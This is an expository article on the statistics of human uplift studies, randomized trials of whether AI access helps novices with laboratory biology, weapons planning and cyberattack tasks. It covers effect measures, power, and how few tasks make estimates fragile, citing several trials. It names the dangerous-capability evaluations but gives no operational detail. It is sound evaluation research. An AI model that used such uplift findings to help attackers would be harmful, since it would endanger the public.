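# Differences between tasks and fragile conclusions in studies of how much AI helps people

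## What human uplift studies measure

A human uplift study is an experiment that compares the performance of people who have access to AI with that of people who don't. Uplift is the difference in performance that the access causes. Researchers have run such studies in medicine, law, education and software engineering, but much of the interest comes from AI safety, where people worry that a language model might help somebody with little training carry out a biological or cyber attack. AI developers and governments use the results to judge whether a model gives that kind of help and what safeguards it needs. Uplift can be zero or negative, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call the name a misnomer because not every such study finds that AI improves performance.

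*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, and it has the usual design of an uplift study. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, and an independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. The 76 people in the internet group could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices and on the network. Over eight weeks, everyone could work on the same five laboratory tasks, which together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from scored it against a fixed criterion for success. The uplift on a task is the AI group's success rate compared with the internet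 group's.

Random assignment lets researchers infer that AI caused a difference in results. If participants had chosen their own arm, the keener or more computer-literate ones might have chosen AI, and their success would have been weak evidence of the models' effect. Random assignment tends to balance such traits across both arms, including traits nobody recorded. To keep that benefit, Hong and colleagues analyzed everyone in their assigned arm, including people in the AI arm who hardly used the models. They counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks. The main result is therefore the effect of having access to AI, which may differ from the effect of using it well. Unlike in a drug trial, participants also know which arm they are in, and their expectations may change how they work.

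An uplift figure also depends on what the comparison group had. Usually this is internet access without AI, but a developer may instead want to know what a new model adds to those already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, covering planning but no laboratory work, that compared novices using the company's own model with novices using a rival model, Kimi K3. This comparison cannot show how much uplift either model provides over the internet alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone condition is meant to detect cases where participants merely pass on what the model wrote.

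### Why benchmarks do not settle the matter

A cheaper way to judge a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers put to the model on its own and can repeat for every release. For a while this was often enough, because a model that knew less than a specialist seemed unlikely to turn a novice into one. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, a co-author of the laboratory trial explains why this reasoning stopped working. By early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A score that high no longer offers that reassurance, but it does not establish that a novice could do the work with the model's help.

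A novice with a model's help still has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and, in a laboratory, carry out the instructions by hand. The first two can be difficult even when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices benchmark questions and found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. Benchmarks also have no control group, so a model can score well on questions that a novice could have answered with an hour of web searching. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output, has a similar problem. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these exercises end once the harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could do with conventional tools.

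For these reasons, people who have to make decisions about models pay for experiments with human participants. Some developers run their own. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's study, one of the largest to date on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In it, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans, with and without a model, and experts graded them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. Both appear as funders of the trial by Hong and colleagues. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a cyber trial that the UK government's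 AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. The participants in a pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), were staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Regulation adds to the demand. The EU's code of practice expects AI providers to carry out evaluations, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists uplift studies among them, beside benchmarks and red teaming.

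Such trials are slow. The one by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, but it took a team of four over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Its estimate applies to the models available that summer. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the earlier models made. The change has been even greater in cyber. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the challenges from RAND's trial to AI agents available in April 2026, and the agents solved each one in under an hour with little human guidance.

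### Three ways to compare two success rates

Suppose 20% of people in the internet arm complete a task and 30% of those in the AI arm do. Researchers can express the uplift in three ways.

The risk difference is the success rate in the AI arm minus the rate in the internet arm, or 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points. The term "risk" comes from medicine and here means only the chance of success. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, or 30 / 20 = 1.5. The odds ratio divides the odds in the same way, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p). The odds are 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43 in the AI arm and 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 in the internet arm, so the odds ratio is about 1.71.

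All three measures describe the same result, but how they compare depends on the success rates. A rise from 2% to 3% has the same risk ratio of 1.5, but the difference is one percentage point and the odds ratio is about 1.52. A rise from 60% to 90% also has a risk ratio of 1.5, but the difference is 30 points and the odds ratio is 6. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare and much larger when success is common. Readers often mistake one for the other, and authors sometimes encourage the mistake. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half.

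The best measure depends on its use. Somebody who wants to know how many more people could complete a task needs the risk difference. Statisticians often work with odds ratios because regression models for yes-or-no outcomes produce them directly. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for a plain ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people alone, because it is easy to read and has no units, which they say makes studies with different scoring systems comparable. That overstates the comparability, because the ratio depends on where a scale starts. If experts grade attack plans from 0 to 10 and the average goes from 4 to 6, the ratio is 1.5. If the same scale is numbered from 1 to 11, the ratio for the same plans is 1.4. A ratio also fails when nobody in the control arm succeeds, because the divisor is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has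 made something newly possible, but in a small study a single lucky participant could produce one.

### Intervals, p-values and power

A study tests only some people, so its result depends partly on chance. If the invented arms have 100 people each, with 20 successes in one and 30 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the risk difference runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true difference. With four times as many people (400 per arm) and the same success rates, the interval would be half as wide, running from about +4 to +16 points.

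A credible interval is written the same way as a confidence interval but comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a stated range of plausible values (the prior) and updates it with the data. Given the prior and the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside a 95% credible interval. Most people also read confidence intervals this way, which is strictly a mistake. Hong and colleagues use confidence intervals for the simple comparisons between arms and credible intervals for the models that combine tasks.

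The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI access had no effect. It is not the probability that AI has no effect. For 20 versus 30 successes out of 100 in each group, the p-value is about 0.10, counting differences in either direction. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one would not qualify. A one-sided test, which counts only differences in favour of AI, gives about 0.05 for the same data. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests for their success rates.

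With enough participants, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues therefore decided in advance to call an uplift material only if it was significant at the 5% level, after correction for the number of comparisons, and amounted to at least 10% of the scale's range.

The opposite error, reading a non-significant result as proof of no effect, is more dangerous in safety work. The risk of this error depends on statistical power, the probability that a study will find a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. If the true rates are 20% and 30%, a study with 100 people per arm and a two-sided test has only about 37% power. Reaching 80% takes about 290 people per arm, and 90% takes nearly 400. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% power for the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse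 than raising a false alarm.

Every such calculation depends on a guess about success rates. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish the core tasks, so they needed about 75 people per arm for 90% power. The real rates turned out much lower. The guess about the control arm matters even when the ratio between the two rates stays fixed. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect worth detecting. Detecting one with 95% power takes roughly 30 people per arm if the rates are 10% and 50%, but over 220 per arm if they are 2% and 10%.

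### Comparing people with each other or with themselves

The calculations so far assume a between-person design, in which each participant works either with AI or without it. People differ a great deal in ability, which makes this comparison less precise. In a within-person design, each participant works under both conditions and serves as their own control, so the study can reach a given precision with fewer participants.

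When a study compares the same person's work with and without AI, it usually has to use different tasks for the two conditions, because someone who has already solved a problem can't attempt it afresh. Zhang and colleagues had ten participants alternate between the two conditions on successive tasks, while another 47 people, who did longer coding exercises, each worked in only one condition. Alternation evens out the differences between people. But if the harder questions happen to be in one condition, their difficulty will look like an effect of AI, unless the researchers balance the questions across participants.

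Gupta and colleagues kept the task the same and had one group write a plan without the model on the first day, then revise it with the model on the second. A second group worked for one day without the model, and a third for one day with it. Comparing the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups is a between-person test of how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch. Comparing the first group's two versions is a within-person test of how much it helps people improve a plan. No group had a second day without the model, so some of the improvement between versions may come from the extra day.

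### People and tasks as two samples

Every uplift study uses a sample of people and a sample of tasks to learn about a wider population of each. A complete statement of what the study sets out to estimate, called its estimand, has to name the people, the tasks, the outcome and the comparison.

Real attackers do not volunteer for studies, so researchers recruit students or professionals whose motives and circumstances differ from theirs. Most studies at least define who is eligible. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and maximum level of education for each field. Participants in the biology part needed at least one relevant college course and could not have finished a degree in the subject.

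The tasks are stand-ins too, since no ethical study can have people carry out an attack. They represent a task population, the wider set of things an attacker might need to do, which researchers seldom describe as carefully as they describe the people. Gupta and colleagues spread their 527 participants across four scenarios, one each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and fixed the weapon and target beforehand. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one specified pathway does not rule out uplift on others.

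Three of the studies above differ widely in how they divide their effort between people and tasks:

| Study | People | Design | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Between-person (77 with AI, 76 without) | 5 laboratory tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Within-person for 10, between-person for 47 | 8 benchmarks, most with many separate questions |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | Between-person (half with AI) | 3 attack chains, each with several steps |

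The last column is harder to fill in than the second because tasks are harder to count than people. An attack chain could count as one task or as each of its steps, and a benchmark as one task or as every question in it. The power calculation behind the laboratory trial avoids this problem because it gives the number of people per arm without a term for how many tasks they attempt.

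## Why few tasks leave an estimate uncertain however many people take part

The number of tasks can be added to the power calculation with a little algebra. Suppose N people take part, half in each arm, and all of them attempt the same J tasks. The estimate of average uplift is the mean score in the AI arm minus the mean score in the internet arm. Chance can move this estimate away from the true average over the task population in two ways. The researchers may have picked tasks on which AI helps unusually much or little, and random assignment may have put more able people in one arm.

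### The variance of an average uplift

AI access raises scores more on some tasks than on others. Let τ be the standard deviation of this uplift across tasks. If a study tests J tasks drawn at random from the task population, their average uplift will vary from draw to draw. Averaging J independent quantities divides the variance by J, so the choice of tasks contributes τ²/J to the variance of the estimate. We call this contribution the task part.

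The difficulty of the tasks doesn't make the estimate more uncertain, because both arms attempt the same tasks. A hard task lowers the mean score in both arms, and subtracting one mean from the other removes whatever the arms have in common, so only differences in uplift between tasks add to the uncertainty.

For the people, average each person's scores over the J tasks, and let s be the standard deviation of these averages among people in the same arm. Each arm has N/2 people, so the variance of its mean is s²/(N/2), or 2s²/N. The arms contain different people, so their chance errors are independent, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. That gives a person part of 4s²/N. Altogether:

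variance of the estimated uplift ≈ τ²/J + 4s²/N

The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly how far the estimate typically lies from the true value. The formula is approximate because it assumes people's averages vary equally in both arms.

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives an equivalent formula. It covers fifteen designs for experiments in which people respond to "targets", such as words, faces or problems, and an uplift trial has one of these designs. It codes the two conditions as +1 and −1, so its standard deviation for the variation between targets is half of τ. It also splits s² into lasting differences between people and the luck of individual attempts. Luck averages out as each person attempts more tasks, so extra tasks also slightly reduce the part of the uncertainty that comes from people.

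N appears only in the person part. With a million participants, researchers would know the uplift on each of their tasks almost exactly. If the uplifts on five tasks were 30, 20, 10, 0 and −10 points, the average for those five would be 10. Another five tasks from the same population might still average 3 or 17, and the million participants provide no direct evidence about those tasks because they never attempted them. Within-person designs have the same limitation, because they make the person part smaller but leave the task part at τ²/J.

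### A worked example

A hypothetical study has 150 people and five tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. The average uplift is 10 points, with a standard deviation of 15 points between tasks. Within each arm, people's mean scores have a standard deviation of 25 points.

A confidence interval is defined in terms of repeating the study, so the analyst has to decide what a repetition would change. One option is to imagine new people attempting the same five tasks, which statisticians call treating the tasks as fixed. This leaves only the person part of the variance, which is 4 × 25²/150 ≈ 16.7. The standard error is √16.7 ≈ 4.1 points, and the interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 2 to 18.

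The other option is to treat the tasks as random, which means imagining the study repeated with new people and five new tasks. The tasks then contribute 15²/5 = 45 to the variance, which brings the total to 61.7 and the standard error to 7.9 points. The interval runs from about −5 to 25. An analyst who treats the tasks as fixed would report a significant uplift from the same data, while one who treats them as random could not rule out an average uplift of zero.

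| People | Tasks | How the analyst treats the tasks | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5 | Fixed | 4.1 | 2 to 18 |
| 150 | 5 | Random | 7.9 | −5 to 25 |
| 300 | 5 | Random | 7.3 | −4 to 24 |
| No limit | 5 | Random | 6.7 | −3 to 23 |
| 150 | 20 | Random | 5.3 | 0 to 20 |

Doubling the number of people barely helps, because it halves the variance from people, which is 16.7, but doesn't change the variance from tasks, which is 45. Even an unlimited number of people would leave a standard error of 6.7. Going from five tasks to twenty with the original 150 people would lower the standard error to 5.3, if the variance from people stayed constant. This comparison ignores the extra time participants would spend on the added tasks.

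The invented study has almost the same numbers of people and tasks as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. RAND's cyber trial had about as many people but only three attack chains. If each chain counts as one task and the invented spreads apply, the RAND trial's standard error would be about 4.0 with the chains treated as fixed and 9.5 with them treated as random.

These figures depend on τ, and 15 points may seem large for an average uplift of 10. Medicine offers some evidence on how much effects vary between items. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) analysed the scores of 5,313 patients from 24 trials of SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. The trials measured depression on a 17-item scale, with items such as low mood, guilt and insomnia. The drugs helped on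 average, but the standard deviation of their effects across items was nearly as large as the average effect. If the same held in the invented study, τ would be about 10 points and the standard error about 6.1, still about 50% larger than the 4.1 from the fixed analysis.

Gilbert and colleagues also ran simulations with 8 to 20 items and found that ignoring this variation can make standard errors up to 50% too small. In the invented example, the standard error is 48% too small, at 4.1 instead of 7.9. A value of τ from antidepressant studies can't be applied to AI. But the items on a depression scale all describe one illness, so the effect of AI probably varies at least as much across separate laboratory procedures or attacks on different computer systems.

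### Five tasks say little about their own spread

The interval from −5 to 25 is still too narrow, because its calculation treats τ as known, while the analyst has to estimate it from the same five tasks. If the true spread is 15 points and uplifts follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation among five tasks will fall between about 5 and 25 points in 95% of studies, even if each task's uplift is measured perfectly. A study that happens to draw five similar tasks will look much more precise than it is.

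The standard remedy is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the t-distribution, because the standard error is itself an estimate. The size of the multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the standard error. Judd and colleagues use Satterthwaite's approximation, which combines the information from people and tasks. For the invented study, it gives about 7.5 degrees of freedom, a multiplier of about 2.33 and an interval from −8 to 28.

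With this correction, adding people barely changes the interval. At 300 participants the standard error is smaller, but a larger share of it comes from the five tasks, so the degrees of freedom fall to about 5.6 and the multiplier rises to about 2.49. The interval still runs from −8 to 28. With unlimited participants there are four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of tasks), the multiplier is 2.78, and the interval runs from −9 to 29. With twenty tasks and 150 people, the correction makes little difference.

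### A fallacy about words

Psychologists met this problem long before studies of AI uplift. Judd and colleagues give the example of a memory researcher who compares how well people remember lists of words under two conditions. The traditional analysis gives each participant one average score over all the words, then tests whether these averages differ between conditions. This accounts for the chance selection of participants but not of words. *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Clark, 1973) criticised this practice and gave it its name. Researchers wanted to draw conclusions about language, but their statistics held only for the words on their lists. Wolsiefer, citing Clark in an article on tests of implicit attitudes, writes that the results apply to other participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli.

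The fallacy produces false positives. Suppose AI access has no average effect over the task population but helps on some tasks and hinders on others, with the same spread of 15 points. A fixed-task analysis of five tasks and 150 people would then find a significant average effect, positive or negative, in about 31% of studies instead of the intended 5%. With 300 people the rate rises to 44%, and with 1,500 to 71%. A larger sample makes the error more likely because it gives a more precise estimate of the average effect on those five tasks alone.

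Forster and Dickinson found similarly high false-positive rates when they simulated language experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Tests that average over either the people or the words can, in extreme cases, exceed the intended rate at least tenfold. They also found that tests that allow for both kinds of variation are very conservative when the words differ little, so these tests will miss real effects. Likewise, if AI helped equally on every task, an uplift study that used a method allowing for differences between tasks would lose precision without any benefit.

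Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that other psychologists had taken Clark's lesson too far, and that an analysis of participants' averages is enough when researchers carefully match or counterbalance the words between conditions. This stops one condition from getting the easier words. An uplift trial already has this protection if both arms attempt the same tasks, which is why task difficulty is not in the formula. Using the same five tasks in both arms does not protect against a large τ, however, because it does not show how much AI would help on a sixth.

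Few researchers outside the study of language took up the warning. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) noted that social psychologists rarely accounted for the fact that their stimuli, such as photographs of faces, were only a sample, despite repeated warnings since 1973. They showed how large the resulting biases can be and proposed multilevel models that treat both people and stimuli as samples as a general remedy. They illustrated the remedy by reanalysing data from well-known studies, including Bem's 2011 experiments on whether people can sense future events.

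In 2014 the same three authors showed that when every participant responds to the same stimuli, adding participants usually does not bring statistical power up to 100%. Instead, power levels off at a ceiling, which can be low if the stimuli are few or varied. In the invented study, the fixed-task calculation gives about 69% power to detect the 10-point uplift with 150 people, and 80% with just under 200. An analyst using the t-distribution to draw a conclusion about the task population would have only about 20% power with five tasks, even with unlimited participants.

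According to Judd and colleagues, many researchers assume that enough participants will always secure adequate power, and design their studies accordingly. A meta-analysis they cite, covering one area of psychology, found an average of 80 participants per study but only 12 targets, which correspond to tasks in an uplift study. As a rule of thumb, when people and targets vary by similar amounts, enlarging the smaller sample helps more. Adding ten targets to ten will usually increase power far more than adding ten people to 300. Uplift researchers have so far concentrated on recruiting people. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, and the largest had nearly 5,000. In a study with five tasks, even 5,000 participants would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few tasks.

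In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extends the argument beyond stimuli to tasks and research sites. Psychologists routinely treat their participants as a sample, but few treat tasks or sites that way, even though they mean to generalise over those too. Yarkoni argues that the result is often "sweeping verbal generalizations" with no meaningful connection to the quantities in the statistical analysis, and sees this mismatch as a central cause of psychology's failed replications.

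### When the narrow interval is right

When a claim is broader than its interval justifies, researchers can either widen the interval or narrow the claim.

Suppose a hospital tests whether an AI tool helps its staff with discharge paperwork, which always consists of the same five steps. The trial covers all five, and a repeat would use the same ones, so the task part of the error is zero. The standard error is 4.1, and the interval from 2 to 18 is correct. Treating the steps as a random sample would add uncertainty about tasks the hospital will never perform, and might lead managers to drop a useful tool.

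A study can also fall between the fixed and random cases. If the target consists of K tasks and the study tests J of them, chosen at random, the task part becomes (1 − J/K) × τ²/J, which is zero when the study tests all K tasks. If it tests five of ten, the task part is half of 45, and the standard error in the invented study is about 6.3. As K grows, the standard error approaches the 7.9 of the fully random case. The choice between fixed and random therefore depends on how much of the target the study has covered.

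Researchers running a safety study can check whether a second team, given the same question, would have to use the same tasks. In psychology, Wells and Windschitl (1999) similarly argue that a study needs several examples of a category whenever those examples might differ from one another.

It is reasonable, up to a point, to treat the five tasks in Hong and colleagues' study as fixed, because they all belong to one workflow. The narrow interval is appropriate for asking how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices with those five exercises. But the paper's title refers to "novice performance in biology", and most readers want to know about more than five exercises. Another team studying that broader question might choose a different biological agent, another route to it, or other exercises to represent the same route. The five tasks are therefore a small sample of those that could be used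 to answer it.

The defence is weaker for the study by Gupta and colleagues if the conclusion concerns a whole class of weapons. The study has one scenario per class, so J is 1 for biological weapons and the task part is the whole of τ², which can't be estimated from one scenario. If uplift had a standard deviation of 15 points between scenarios on a 100-point scale, the uplift in one scenario would differ from the average for its class by more than 10 points about half the time. Ten points is the smallest uplift that Gupta and colleagues would call material. Their result could therefore be correct for the chosen scenario but a poor guide to the class.

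In cyber, the defence works for an organisation that wants to know whether novices with AI could break into its own network, provided that the test reproduces that network. RAND's trial was about the use of frontier models in offensive cyberattacks more generally. Its three attack chains are a very small sample of real targets, which run many different systems with different weaknesses. Counting each step of a chain as a separate task would raise the nominal number of tasks, J, but steps in the same simulated network share much of what makes AI helpful or unhelpful there. One practitioner working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a big challenge was whether the test environments were realistic enough, and adding steps in the same environment would not resolve that doubt.

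The benchmark study by Zhang and colleagues has a similar problem on a larger scale. If AI helps more on some of its eight benchmarks than on others, the task part of the variance is the sum of two terms: the variance between benchmarks divided by eight, and the variance between questions divided by the number of questions. Having many questions makes only the second term tiny. If average uplift varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of, say, 10 points, the benchmarks contribute a standard error of about 3.5 points, however many questions each one contains.

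Defenders of fixed tasks also argue, with good reason, that the formula for the wider interval wrongly assumes that researchers draw tasks at random. Researchers always choose tasks by hand, for reasons of safety, cost and relevance, from a population that nobody has listed. The narrow interval has a firmer basis because the researchers did assign people to arms at random, and this alone justifies a conclusion about the people and tasks in the study.

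Few readers want a conclusion that applies only to the 150 volunteers who took part. Most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches, and analysts still treat such participants as a sample of some larger group. This is a rough approximation, but anyone who accepts it for people has little reason to reject it for tasks. Leaving τ out requires the much stronger assumption that untested tasks would show the same average uplift as the tested ones. Because researchers pick the tasks by hand, even the wider interval may be too narrow. It allows for chance in which tasks were selected, but not for a systematic difference between the tasks that researchers can safely run and those that an attacker would face.

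## How one unusual task can create or hide an average effect

When a study has few tasks, one of them can largely determine the average. Suppose AI access raises scores by 0, 2, 3, 5 and 40 points on five tasks. The average uplift is 50/5 = 10 points, although the uplift isn't close to 10 on any single task. Without the last task, the average would be 10/4 = 2.5 points.

An unusual task can also hide an effect. If AI raises scores by 15 points on each of four tasks and lowers them by 40 on a fifth, the average effect is (60 − 40)/5 = 4 points. The drop might happen because the models give confident but wrong advice on that task. A reader who sees only the average might conclude that AI hardly matters, although it changes scores a lot on every task.

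An interval that treats the tasks as a sample gives some warning. Even if the study measured each task's uplift perfectly, the 95% interval would run from −11 to 31 points for the first set of tasks and from −27 to 35 for the second. But five tasks with evenly spread uplifts could produce intervals just as wide, so the analyst has to look at the tasks separately to find out whether one is responsible.

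### Checking one task at a time

A leave-one-task-out check recalculates the average several times, omitting a different task each time. For the first set, the five results are 12.5, 12, 11.75, 11.25 and 2.5, so the conclusion depends on the last task. Omitting a task moves the average by that task's distance from the original average, divided by the number of tasks that remain. The last task is 30 points above the average and four tasks remain, so the average falls by 7.5 points. In a study with 20 tasks, omitting a task equally far above the average would lower it by only about 1.6 points.

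The median, the middle value when the uplifts are in order, is 3 points for the first set and 15 for the second. The first set's median would still be 3 if the last task's uplift were 90 points instead of 40. This is useful if that task's result is an error, but if the 40 points are real, leaving them out is dangerous because an attack may depend on one difficult step. Reporting the median beside the average is best, because a large gap between them is a sign that a few tasks are unusual.

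A plot with one row per task shows more than either number, but it needs an interval for each task because extreme results are often partly luck. If 15 people attempt a task, split between two arms, and about half of them succeed, the standard error of the uplift on that task is about 26 percentage points. If AI helps equally with five such tasks, each attempted by different people, the largest measured uplift will on average be about 30 points above the mean of the five. Partial pooling, which a later section explains, reduces this exaggeration.

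Leaving out one task at a time can miss unusual tasks that come in groups. If five tasks have uplifts of 0, 2, 3, 40 and 40, the average is 17. Removing one of the 40s leaves the average above 11, but removing both drops it below 2. In the antidepressant trials that Gilbert and colleagues analysed, the drugs' effect on a log-odds scale was more than three times as large on six core items, such as low mood and guilt, as on the other eleven. Removing any one of the six would leave five others like it. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a trial using only the six-item version of the scale could make the same drugs look more effective. An uplift study can check for such groups by also leaving out related tasks together, such as all the questions from one benchmark or all the steps in one simulated network.

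### Single items in school tests

In *Heterogeneity of item-treatment interactions masks complexity and generalizability in randomized controlled trials*, Ahmed, Bertling and colleagues (2023) ran this check by reanalysing 15 trials of school programmes in low- and middle-income countries. The programmes ranged from teacher training to free eyeglasses. Many trials covered several grades or subjects, so the data included 84 tests, with an average of about 25 items each, and more than 265,000 students.

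They removed each item in turn and recalculated the programme's effect. In the most extreme case, a programme had raised test scores by a statistically significant 0.11 standard deviations (p = 0.036). Without one item, the gain was 0.066. By their calculation, that item accounted for 37% of the effect ("nearly 40%" in the abstract). If every item in a 25-item test contributed equally, each would account for 4%.

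This was the worst of more than 2,000 removals, so it isn't typical, but milder differences were common. Ahmed and colleagues found that the programme affected 25% of items differently from the rest of their test, compared with about 5% expected by chance. After a strict correction for the number of items on each test, 45 of the 84 tests still had at least one such item.

They also found a possible hidden effect. A programme of school grants and teacher bonuses appeared to do nothing on average, but might have had a significant effect if its test had left out the two items that responded least. They then simulated tests with other mixtures of sensitive and insensitive items. Of the 29 tests with significant effects, 12 (41%) had effects that could have been zero once the simulation allowed for this variation. The reanalysis merged different versions of each programme and ignored the fact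 that students share schools, so these figures can't settle whether the original trials' conclusions were right. They do show that one item can matter a great deal, even in tests with many more items than most laboratory trials have tasks. In a trial with five equally weighted tasks, each task makes up 20% of the average.

### When to leave a task out

If such a check finds an unusual task, the size of its effect alone doesn't justify deleting it. In the first invented study, the 40-point task may correctly show that AI helps enormously with one kind of task, and the wider task population may contain many more like it. Deleting it also understates how much effects vary between tasks. Without the 40-point task, the interval shrinks from (−11 to 31) to (−1 to 6). The estimate looks far more precise, even though the analyst has collected no new data and knows less about the task population.

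A good reason to exclude a task concerns how the researchers ran or scored it, such as a faulty answer key or an answer that leaked to one arm of the study. The reason would still apply if the result had gone the other way. Ahmed and colleagues excluded items that fewer than 2% or more than 98% of students answered correctly. This rule uses the success rate of all students together, so it does not select items by how much the programme helped.

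Some reasons for excluding a participant seem independent of the result but aren't. In Tabach's *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), 21 people wrote opinion pieces with access to a chatbot, and about half of them received a warning that an AI detector would scan their text. In 1,999 comparisons, 251 judges then chose which of two pieces a human had written. They picked the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When Tabach removed one warned writer, the figure fell to 52.1%, so that writer accounted for about half of the effect. The writer had never used the chatbot, but excluding them for that reason could remove part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure, because the warning may have discouraged them from using it.

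Tabach concludes that no single document drives the result, and notes that judges chose 15 of the 23 warned documents more than half the time, but only 5 of the 18 unwarned ones. These counts are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The significance test (p = 0.0002) treated the 1,999 choices as independent, so it did not account for the small number of writers.

### A study with 210 questions

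One odd benchmark could change the average effect in the benchmark study by Zhang and colleagues, although one odd question should hardly matter because the study has far more tasks than any laboratory trial. The ten people who alternated between working with and without AI answered written and multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks over two months. The researchers describe them as non-STEM, and most had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology. The other 47, who had a STEM background and some Python experience, did the long exercises from the remaining two benchmarks, Long-Form Virology and ABC-Bench. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one arm and, typically, one exercise. The AI arm had access to several leading models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

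The next table gives the number of tasks in each benchmark and the number of people who attempted each task. The last three columns show each benchmark's share of an overall average if every task, every attempt or every benchmark counted equally. The number of attempts is approximate because it is calculated by multiplying the number of tasks by the number of people per task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | People per task | Weight by task | Weight by attempt | Weight by benchmark |
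|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 15 | 0.5% | 3% | 12.5% |
| ABC-Bench | 3 | 15 | 1% | 10% | 12.5% |
| World Class Biology | 20 | 2 | 10% | 9% | 12.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 2 | 29% | 26% | 12.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 2 | 19% | 18% | 12.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 2 | 19% | 18% | 12.5% |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 2 | 13% | 12% | 12.5% |
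| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 1 | 9% | 4% | 12.5% |

The main result is an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues report accuracies of about 5% and over 17%, which correspond to odds of roughly 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053 and 0.17/0.83 ≈ 0.205. The second is about 3.9 times the first, which agrees with 4.16 allowing for rounding, but the accuracies themselves differ by a factor of about 3.4. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, repeats the abstract's wording and describes novices with AI as roughly four times more accurate. This treats the odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies, a modest mistake here because the two are close when success rates are this low.

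### How the weights change the headline

Zhang and colleagues give scores for both arms on the Virology Capabilities Test (27.7% with AI, 5.1% without), the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (41.3% and 10.4%) and Long-Form Virology (53.4% and 58.2%). Even with just these three tests, the average effect can depend heavily on how each test is weighted.

| Weighting | With AI | Without AI | Difference | Ratio |
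|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task equal | 33% | 8% | 26 points | 4.3 |
| Every attempt equal | 35% | 11% | 24 points | 3.2 |
| Every benchmark equal | 41% | 25% | 16 points | 1.7 |

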